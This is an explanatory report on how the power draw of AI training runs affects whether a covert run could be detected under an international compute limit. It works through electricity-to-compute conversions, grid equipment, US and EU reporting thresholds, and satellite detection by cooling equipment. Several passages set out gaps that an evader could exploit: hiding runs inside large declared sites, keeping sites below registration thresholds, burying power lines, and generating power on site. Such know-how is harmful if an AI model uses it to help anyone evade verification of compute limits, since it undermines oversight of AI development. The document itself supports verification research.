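# How the difficulty of hiding an AI training run grows with its power draw

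## How much electricity does a training run draw?

During a training run, computer chips process a very large amount of data and adjust an AI model's internal numbers until the model does its task well. The largest runs use a hundred thousand or more specialised chips for months. The chips sit together in data centres and turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, which other machinery has to carry outdoors.

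Governments that come to see the most capable models as a catastrophic risk may want to limit large training runs by national law or treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such an agreement needs verification, because some states or companies would see an advantage in breaking the limit. Verification is a process that gives one party confidence that another is keeping to the rules.

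Electricity use is an obvious sign for a verifier to look for, since training a large model requires it. Whether this would work depends a good deal on the size of the run. A one-gigawatt run needs a hundred times the power of a ten-megawatt run and produces a very different model, so the first step is to work out how much training each amount of electricity allows.

### Power and computation

A watt measures the rate of energy use. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A one-gigawatt site draws enough power for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, and most public figures on the size of AI data centres come from it.

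A data centre's power can be given as IT power or facility power. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling and the losses in converting and distributing electricity, and is typically about 1.3 times as high. The ratio varies with the operator. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 at peak for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless there is better evidence. Confusing the two figures makes an estimate wrong by roughly a third, and press reports are often unclear about which one they use. From here on, "megawatts" refers to IT power unless otherwise stated.

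A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions, and training compute is the total number of these operations in a run. Recent frontier runs, those at or near the largest scale of their time, take around 10^26 FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) equates this to about 400 million years of work for the whole human population, at one calculation per person per second. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.

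Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100. A round, conservative figure for that chip is 10^15 FLOP/s. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and at 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use, the H100 is rated at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

No run reaches its chips' rated speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some fail and need replacing. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable working assumption.

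### The conversion

These quantities multiply together:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Starting from megawatts also requires knowing the power per chip. Epoch AI estimated this for Grok 4, a model that xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch multiplied that by 2.03 to include other hardware, such as network switches, then by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and then by three quarters, because draw during training averages about that share of the peak. The result is just under 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Without the factor for cooling and power conversion, the draw is 1.42 kW at peak and about 1.07 kW on average, so 1.3 kW is also a usable mid-range figure for IT power alone.

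One megawatt runs about 770 H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.1 × 10^17 useful operations per second, or a little over 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). The total scales in proportion to both the power and the length of the run.

| IT power | Facility power | H100 chips | FLOP in 100 days | Hardware of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
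| 10 MW | 13 MW | 7,700 | 2.6 × 10^25 | The GPT-4 cluster, in computing speed |
| 100 MW | 130 MW | 77,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 | Colossus 1 as it stood in September 2024 |
| 1 GW | 1.3 GW | 770,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | The largest sites of late 2026 |

Some sources round to 1 kW per chip, and so to 10,000 H100s for 10 MW.

Even the smallest of these cases, 10 MW, almost exactly matches the computing speed used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI probably used 25,000 chips of an older type with a combined speed of 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. About 7,500 H100s match that speed. At the next size up, xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

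Epoch AI's separate estimates of Grok 4's chip time and compute provide a test of the conversion. The run took 246 million H100-hours, which the formula converts to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's figure is roughly 5 × 10^26, so the formula is low by about 30%. That error is tolerable, particularly as Epoch's inputs rest on public statements from xAI that Epoch describes as often vague. Spread over about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the chip time comes to a little over 100 days. The run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an average over that period of about 125 MW for the whole facility, or 105 MW for the computing equipment.

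A developer can use less power by training for longer, up to a point. Ten megawatts of H100s would produce nearly 10^26 FLOP in a year, but would need about five years to reach Grok 4's total. Developers have been lengthening their runs by 26% to 50% a year, and many runs now exceed 100 days. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow to 10–20% a year, because the field moves so fast that a developer who trains for too long finishes with an outdated model. Someone evading a limit might be willing to train for longer, but would face the same problem.

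Newer chips yield more computation per megawatt than the table allows for, and the size of that gain is visible in today's largest sites.

### The largest sites

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. The next largest are Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the source of these figures, compares them with the average draw of the city of San Diego, about 800 MW. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. New Carlisle could plausibly be anywhere between 740 and 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

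The order changes when the sites are ranked by computing capacity. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Abilene at just over 1.0 million and New Carlisle at 818,000. Dividing power by capacity gives 1.27 kW per H100-equivalent at New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips, compared with about 0.85 kW at Colossus 2 and 0.81 kW at Abilene. The 1.3 kW used in the conversion is therefore close for New Carlisle, but it understates the computing capacity per megawatt at Colossus 2 and Abilene by factors of about 1.5 and 1.6.

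The record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest now planned, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

### What one run takes

These capacities set upper limits on the size of a training run. If SpaceXAI used every chip in Colossus 2 to train one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the run would use almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP by this conversion, seven or eight times Grok 4's training compute. A real run will fall well below that for several reasons.

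Epoch AI estimates that sites use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Companies also use the chips to answer users' requests (inference) and to test ideas at smaller scale before a full training run. Epoch AI describes AI's power use as split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. The evidence for OpenAI is a little firmer. The company reported 1.9 GW of computing capacity across all its sites at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its compute that year was divided about evenly between inference and research and development. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs, which produce the released models, used less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three developers, including OpenAI. Assuming that share held in 2025, these runs used less than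 an eighth of OpenAI's compute that year.

Estimates for the single largest run are scarcer and less up to date than estimates for sites. Epoch AI, working with EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, found that the largest runs had passed 100 MW and that their power draw had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw* still gave "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026, but it draws on Epoch's model database and so is not independent confirmation.

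In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run so far. The run used more than 100,000 chips at a Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it was the company's first run above 100,000. The chips were NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell type, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). They come in cabinets of 72, and the processors in one cabinet use over 100 kW. A hundred thousand chips fill about 1,400 cabinets, so the processors alone use at least 140 MW. Including the remaining servers and networking, the usual figure is nearer 2 kW per chip, or about 200 MW of IT power at peak. If average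 draw was three quarters of that, as Epoch assumes for Grok 4, the run drew about 150 MW on average.

So a frontier run in late 2026 draws about 150 to 200 MW, and perhaps more, since "more than 100,000" gives no upper limit and other developers have published less information. That roughly matches Epoch's trend, starting from 100 MW a year earlier. If the Texas site was Abilene, where OpenAI says it trained the earlier GPT-5.5, Astra's run needed about a quarter of the site's current capacity.

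Current frontier training runs draw hundreds of megawatts, and ten megawatts is about a twentieth of what one needs. A gigawatt is as much as the largest sites can supply, and no publicly known run uses all of it. Runs may reach that level fairly soon. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned plans for 400,000 chips to follow Astra's 100,000, and at 2 kW each the 400,000 would draw 800 MW. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, though it doesn't claim that anyone will manage to supply that much power.

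### Hiding a site and hiding a run

Someone who wants to train a model in breach of a limit could hide either the site or the run. A covert site is a data centre that the enforcers do not know exists or mistake for something else. A declared site is one whose owner has reported it to the enforcers. The owner could still hide a run there by passing it off as inference or permitted research.

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two goals for a verifier, locating computing hardware and checking that hardware in a known place is not carrying out a large training run. A verifier can achieve the first without the second. Epoch can often find a data centre, measure it from satellite images and name its owner, and still not know who uses it or how much of it they use, because contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret.

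A larger run is harder to hide at a covert site, because the site has to get all of its power without attracting notice. At a declared site, the power supply is already known, and a given run is easier to hide if the site is bigger. For example, the 10 MW run in the table, which uses 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, takes 100 days on 7,700 H100s. The whole of Colossus 2 could finish it in about sixteen hours, or 1/140 of the site could do it in the same 100 days.

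This means that what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting would have to be very thorough. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. The 10 MW run needs about 18 million H100-hours. Colossus 2 can supply the equivalent of nearly 2.7 billion in 100 days, so even if a verifier had confirmed 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be enough for the run. Monitoring the chips' power consumption might help to tell training from other work. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably difficult when the operator is a well-resourced state trying to mislead the verifier, but that temporary access to the operator's code could make it feasible.

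## What electrical equipment does each size of load need?

A power station's generators usually produce electricity at 10 to 25 kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts). Transformers next to the station raise this to between 115 and 765 kV, and transmission lines carry the power across country on tall towers. A substation, a fenced yard of transformers and switches, lowers the voltage again. Distribution feeders, the smaller lines that run along streets, then carry the power to customers at about 4 to 35 kV. A last transformer at the building lowers the voltage to the few hundred volts that servers run on.

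A small data centre gets its power from a feeder, as an office block does. A large one needs more than a feeder can carry, so it connects to transmission lines through its own substation.

### Why larger loads need higher voltages

The limit on a wire is its current, measured in amperes, because current heats the metal. Grids use alternating current on sets of three wires, for which

current = power / (1.73 × voltage × power factor)

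The 1.73 is the square root of three and comes from the three-wire arrangement. The power factor, about 0.95 for a data centre, accounts for current that does no useful work.

A 10 MW load at 13.8 kV, a common feeder voltage in the United States, draws 10,000,000 / (1.73 × 13,800 × 0.95), or about 440 amperes. Feeders typically carry 400 to 600 amperes, so one feeder is enough. At the same voltage, a gigawatt load would draw 44,000 amperes and need more than seventy feeders. At 345 kV it would draw about 1,760 amperes, which a single transmission circuit can carry. The heat lost in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so raising the voltage 25-fold cuts the loss by a factor of 625.

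A run with 10 MW of IT power needs about 13 MW of facility power, or 570 amperes at 13.8 kV, which is close to the limit of one feeder. That limit depends heavily on the local utility's distribution voltage. A 600-ampere feeder delivers about 12 MW at 12.5 kV and about 34 MW at 34.5 kV. Utilities use both voltages, so the same 10 MW run might need a new substation in one county but only a new feeder in the next.

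### The equipment at each size

The loads below are facility power. The entries reflect general US engineering practice and are approximate, since each utility has its own rules.

| Facility power | Usual connection | Own substation? | Main transformers | Line corridor | Circuits, with backup | Time to connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | Feeder, 12–35 kV | No | One small unit at the building | None beyond the street | 1 | Months |
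| 10 MW | Feeder, 12–35 kV, sometimes 69 kV | Sometimes | 1–2 | Roadside poles or a street duct | 1–2 | Months to 2 years |
| 100 MW | 115–230 kV | Yes | About 3 | 25–45 m wide | 2 | 2–4 years |
| 300 MW | 138–345 kV | Yes | About 4 | 30–50 m wide | 2 or more | 3–5 years |
| 1,000 MW | 230–500 kV | Yes, often several | About 11 | 45–60 m wide, often more than one | 2–4 | 3–7 years or more |

The transformer counts for the three largest loads assume one spare at each site. They also assume that each unit carries 50 MW at the 100 MW site and 100 MW at the two larger sites. The larger units often weigh more than 100 tonnes and travel by special transport. A gigawatt site also has hundreds of smaller transformers beside its buildings.

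An operator that only trains models could manage with one line and no spare transformer, but it would still need the substation. Data centre operators usually want a second circuit because their customers expect constant service, whereas a training run saves its progress regularly and can resume after a power cut.

The waiting times are the least certain column because they depend on whether the existing grid has room. A new transmission line can take much longer to build than the data centre itself. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, and its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites trade groups' estimate that a large new load may take only one to two years to build. The order adds that such customers often want power sooner than a utility can finish traditional upgrades. Someone in a hurry therefore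 has a reason to look for a site that already has a large grid connection.

### Can satellites see the lines?

A treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies partly on this equipment being easy to see. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to find all but the smallest clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, and that even public satellite images show such lines at aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which have comparable power needs. An operator could bury the line, but they say this would take a long time and the work would be visible to satellites. They doubt that any large data centre currently gets its power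 through buried lines.

Aluminium smelters are a good comparison for the largest sites. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW. Desalination plants draw less. At a typical 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, a very large plant producing 500,000 cubic metres a day draws a little over 70 MW. These comparisons support the argument for sites that draw high tens of megawatts or more, but they don't apply to a 10 MW site on a street feeder.

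Scher and colleagues do rate electrical power monitoring as useful at close to that size. For one country checking on another, they rate it very useful at 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents and give no rating at 1,000 or below. For a government searching its own territory, they rate it only somewhat useful at the two larger sizes. These ratings are judgments and aren't based on measurements. Ten thousand H100s need about 13 MW of IT power and 17 MW at the connection, which two feeders at 13.8 kV or one at 34.5 kV could supply without a transmission line. The high rating at 10,000 chips would therefore have to depend on meters and utility records, which a foreign verifier sees only if the host country shares them.

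It is unclear whether burying the transmission line would work for larger sites, but cost would not prevent it. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, a state utility regulator, has estimated that buried transmission lines cost 4 to 14 times as much as overhead ones, and that an underground 138 kV line costs about $2 million a mile. That estimate is old, so suppose the price is now five times as high. Ten miles would then cost $100 million. A site with 100 MW of IT power would hold 77,000 H100s, which would cost about $2.4 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give of $500,000 for sixteen, so burying the line would add about 4% to the chip bill.

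The construction work for an underground cable is harder to hide. Crews need access for heavy vehicles, and they dig a trench along the whole route and build concrete vaults every few hundred metres to join the lengths of cable. Afterwards the utility keeps the strip clear of trees, and a tall structure stands where the cable leaves an overhead line. The substation at the data centre usually stays above ground. In open country all this is visible from above for months, and an analyst can look for it later in archived images. Long alternating-current cables also need extra equipment along the route, because the cable itself uses part of its current capacity.

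Utilities in cities such as London and New York routinely run high-voltage cables under the streets, and roadworks there attract no attention. The argument about burial is therefore weaker for a site in a dense city than for a remote one, though few cities have both the land and the spare grid capacity for a load of several hundred megawatts.

The claim about today's data centres is probably right, but it is weak evidence about a covert site, because their operators have no reason to pay to bury their power lines. A visible line also shows only that a site uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues accept this, and suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

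### Which rules apply at which size?

Even a 1 MW site needs an application, a contract and a meter to connect to the public grid, so the utility has records of it. As the load grows, more organisations see these records, and some start to ask what the electricity is for.

The lowest threshold comes from the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use every year. It exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of military projects.

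The United States has no national equivalent yet. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed a yearly survey of every data centre designed for 1 MW or more of IT power. It expects about 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The proposal's definition of a data centre covers separate buildings, clearly marked-off areas within buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports. Public comments are due by 26 January 2027, and the EIA plans to run the survey that year.

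It is not settled whether operators will have to answer. The agency's pilot surveys, which approached 196 companies in three regions, were voluntary (EIA 2026). In April the agency told two senators that it planned a mandatory national survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026). Voltgrid News points out that the November notice does not specify whether responses will be mandatory.

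Even a mandatory survey would give a verifier limited help. The EIA would publish only totals, because a 2018 confidentiality law restricts such data to statistical use. Sharing the survey responses with other countries would require a change in the law. Scher and colleagues expect electricity data to be easier to share between countries than other intelligence because it is less sensitive, which may be true of a utility's own records. The survey also relies on operators to fill in the form, and the operator of a covert site presumably wouldn't. A report from the utility would be a better check. 商傳媒, citing the legal news site JD Supra, says that a bill Congress passed on 1 December requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing form that utilities complete.

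The next set of US rules starts at 50 MW and is meant to keep the grid stable. Large computing sites can switch off together in a fraction of a second, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, has documented several disturbances that such sites caused or made worse. In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit standards for these sites by 31 December 2026, along with criteria for registering their owners and operators.

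NERC's first draft, in April, would have applied to sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV or above. In August it raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV (Brinckman 2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*). NERC counted 41,827 MW of data-centre load in operation and expected another 37,675 MW by the end of 2027. The 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of the combined load, and a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. The remaining 14% is about 11,300 MW, roughly the total draw of nearly 900 sites with 10 MW of IT power each. Leaving out that much load is acceptable for grid stability, but it means many small sites are unregistered.

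Some regional grid operators are setting up their own records of large users. In July, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, proposed a registry of these users and powers to cut their supply during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC rejected most of PJM's wider plan on 9 October, partly because it intruded on states' powers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*), but the tracking of large users survived (Breslin, 2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). 商傳媒 reports that utilities will have to register every customer of 50 MW or more.

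The rules for studying a new load before it connects are less settled. A study determines whether nearby lines and substations can take the load and what the utility has to build. In June FERC issued orders asking six regional grid operators to propose reforms, according to the energy research group RMI. In its order to PJM, FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM lacked clear rules for these studies. FERC thought it reasonable to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kV. A site with several connection points would count as one load. FERC also suggested requiring applicants to describe the load and disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere. PJM replied in November with a plan to study new loads and new power stations in the same one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid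 operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

Texas law already sets a threshold, which applies to loads of 75 MW or more. Brinckman notes that it covers computing and other industry alike and sets no minimum voltage. This helps in finding covert sites. NERC's proposal covers only sites that mainly contain computing equipment, so the owner of a data centre that passes for a factory could choose not to register. In Texas, a factory of that size would have to go through the same process as a data centre.

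NERC counts total connected load and the EIA counts IT power, so comparing their thresholds requires a conversion. The table applies the usual ratio of 1.3 to the grid rules and shows how much training an H100 site at each threshold could do in 100 days.

| Rule | Threshold | IT power | FLOP in 100 days | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting | 0.5 MW of IT power | 0.5 MW | 1.3 × 10^24 | In force |
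| EIA survey | 1 MW of IT power | 1 MW | 2.6 × 10^24 | Proposed |
| NERC registration | 50 MW, at 100 kV or more | 38 MW | 1.0 × 10^26 | Proposed |
| PJM registry | 50 MW | 38 MW | 1.0 × 10^26 | Approved |
| Texas large-load rules | 75 MW | 58 MW | 1.5 × 10^26 | In force |

A site drawing just under 50 MW could carry out a training run of about 10^26 FLOP without appearing in either of the 50 MW registers, and newer chips would raise that compute by half or more. A current frontier run needs roughly 200 to 260 MW of facility power, several times the highest threshold. A 10 MW run is below all the grid rules, and in the United States only its utility would be sure to know about it.

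All of these grid records depend on the site taking its power from the public grid. FERC's suggested definition leaves out loads that share a connection with a power station, which FERC is dealing with in a separate case. A site that generated all its power on site would not need to apply for a grid connection.

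## Why are larger sites easier to find?

A data centre that generates its own electricity can avoid the paperwork of a grid connection, but it still has to get rid of its heat. At a large site, the cooling equipment fills much of the roof or the ground beside the building. A verifier can look for that equipment wherever the power comes from.

Larger sites are easier to find because they give off stronger signals and fewer ordinary facilities resemble them. A detection method's reference class is the set of ordinary facilities that it cannot distinguish from a covert site. That class includes millions of buildings if the covert site has one rooftop air-conditioning unit, but very few if it has seventy large cooling fans.

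### Measuring a site by its cooling

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating power, because the amount of equipment has to match the amount of heat.

The equipment comes in a few recognisable types. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, have a few much larger fans. Epoch's analysts identify the type from satellite images, preferably with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and then count the units and their fans and measure them. They built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The site's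 power follows from

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead is a little more than one, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat that the equipment has to remove.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of the building's cooling capacity, based on these fans, is 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons per minute, that flow provides just under 212 MW of cooling, within 1% of the estimate.

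Each of the Omaha fans therefore handles about 15 MW. One fan of that size could cool a site with 10 MW of IT power, while a gigawatt site would need at least about seventy. Small sites normally use smaller equipment, but total cooling capacity still grows in proportion to the load.

In the few cases where Epoch could check the method, two estimates almost exactly matched a known cooling capacity, and the others fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. But Epoch adjusted the model using some of the same reference values, so errors at a new site could be larger. Based on product specifications, an estimate could be off by up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

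Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site, and their first estimate was 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre is harder to assess because it has no obvious fans outside. Epoch's model doesn't cover this design, yet such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which implies a load of tens of megawatts. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

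### Finding a site in the first place

All of this assumes that someone already knows where the site is. Epoch learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and uses images mainly to confirm and measure them. Sometimes images also help with the search. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked over Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at Amazon's site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

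Epoch warns that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in any of its sources, and that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. As of 3 December 2026, it estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The rest isn't necessarily hard to find, because Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. A government with more analysts and its own satellites would cover more. Still, a capable team working full time on public sources has yet to account for about half of the capacity, even though hardly any of the owners were trying to hide it.

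The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more doubtful about searching from images alone, concluding that this may not be feasible even for very large data centres because the buildings can look too generic. Cost is also an obstacle for private researchers. Commercial images sell for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single pass over the eight million square kilometres of the contiguous United States would cost $120 million at the lowest price and over $2 billion at $300. A government could afford the lower figure and could narrow the search to land near transmission lines, but the cheapest images may not be sharp enough to show cooling fans.

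Construction is easier to spot than a finished building, and a larger site makes it much easier. The report follows a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the developer Khazna announced in October 2024. An image from May 2024 already showed two fenced construction yards. By October, even free images with ten-metre pixels showed the outline of the site. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August.

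Anyone checking that area would have had a year and a half to notice the work. The site covered 100,000 square metres, or about a thousand pixels in the free images. A 10 MW facility can fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, or twenty pixels, and it may go into an existing building and need no visible groundwork. The Federation therefore concentrates its analysis on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

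### At what size does detection fail?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to find the facility size below which each detection method stops working. They considered four sizes and assumed at first that nobody had disguised the site. They rounded power draw to 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so their 10,000-chip facility draws 10 MW.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellites | Aircraft | Power records |
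|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable from the cooling equipment | Same equipment, seen more closely | Load is visible, but some other customers have similar ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Difficult, since the chillers look like a hospital's | Little better | Difficult, since many businesses have similar loads |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinguishing feature | No distinguishing feature | No distinguishing feature |

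A site with 10,000 chips is easier to find than one with 1,000 because of the type of cooling it uses. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are only economical above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW site is therefore likely to have them, and they look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. In a US government survey, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

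That 3% still amounts to well over a hundred thousand small buildings with a cooling tower, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings and almost all of them are below that size. The amount of cooling for the floor area is a better clue than the presence of a tower. Ten megawatts from 2,000 square metres is 5,000 watts per square metre, while an office needs about 100. An analyst who measures the cooling equipment and compares it with the floor area should find very few ordinary buildings that come close.

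A site with 1,000 chips usually has an air-cooled chiller on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same machines, and central chillers serve 19% of US commercial floorspace. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container cooled by ordinary packaged air-conditioning units, which are found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Aircraft can photograph a site from an angle and in centimetre-scale detail, which helps identify ambiguous equipment. But they can photograph only the outside of the building, and a state can bar them from its airspace.

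Larger sites are easier to find in power records because fewer other customers draw as much steady power. Most businesses use much less electricity at night, while a data centre's load stays nearly flat. A utility would certainly notice such a customer at 10 MW, but it wouldn't necessarily know what the customer was doing, because paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospital campuses also draw steady power. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the EIA has identified 137 of these in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. At 1 MW, the customers with similar loads also include cold stores, telephone exchanges and large supermarkets, and at 100 kW they include a good part of the millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

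The main test behind the 10 MW figure is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the only four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This fits the argument about cooling equipment, but the evidence is weak. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, and the strength of the result depends on that number. With ten sites, a classifier that misses a quarter of larger sites would still find all ten about one time in eighteen. With a hundred, finding every site would make a miss rate much above 3% unlikely. The four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a classifier that finds half of small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. They also don't report how often the program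 mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters as much as its misses if a verifier is to run it over a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but doesn't establish the smallest site that can be detected. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that don't appear in open research.

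Epoch's warning about sites under 100 MW is consistent with a breaking point of 10 MW because finding a site and recognising it are different tasks. A classifier judges an image that someone gives it. Epoch must first learn which places to look at, and a 30 MW site gets much less press coverage than a 300 MW one. Amazon's buildings without visible fans suggest that an analyst who relied on cooling alone would miss some sites well above 10 MW, even if nobody had disguised them. So 10 MW is best understood as roughly the size below which recognition starts to fail under good conditions. A search that depends on news and public documents is already unreliable for some larger sites. Disguised sites are harder still to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule one out even at 100,000 H100-equivalents.

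### How many ordinary sites are there?

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) has the best public count of data centres by size. It estimates that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, and 110 to 225 above 100 MW. These are 70% intervals, so each has about a 30% chance of missing the true number. Pilz and Heim estimated the number of the largest sites by adding up what big technology companies reported and checking the result against the industry's total electricity use. They expected to have missed many sites, especially in China and among the smaller data centres that companies run for themselves. The power figures include cooling, so 10 MW means a little under 8 MW of IT power.

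The counts are also out of date. Newer ones show fast growth, but they mostly group sites by owner instead of power, so they can't be compared directly. The largest cloud and internet companies had 1,136 big data centres in operation at the end of 2024, twice as many as five years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025). They had 1,297 by the third quarter of 2025, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler spending patterns raise data center capacity growth*. If most of these exceed 10 MW, the true number above that size is already near or beyond the top of Pilz and Heim's range.

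Many more large data centres are planned. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts almost 1,500 in the worldwide pipeline. Almost half are in the United States, where they would add about 45 GW of IT power, or some 60 MW each. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals above 100 MW in the first half of 2026. Companies will not build all of them, but 84 is more than half the roughly 140 sites of that size that Pilz and Heim estimated existed in 2023.

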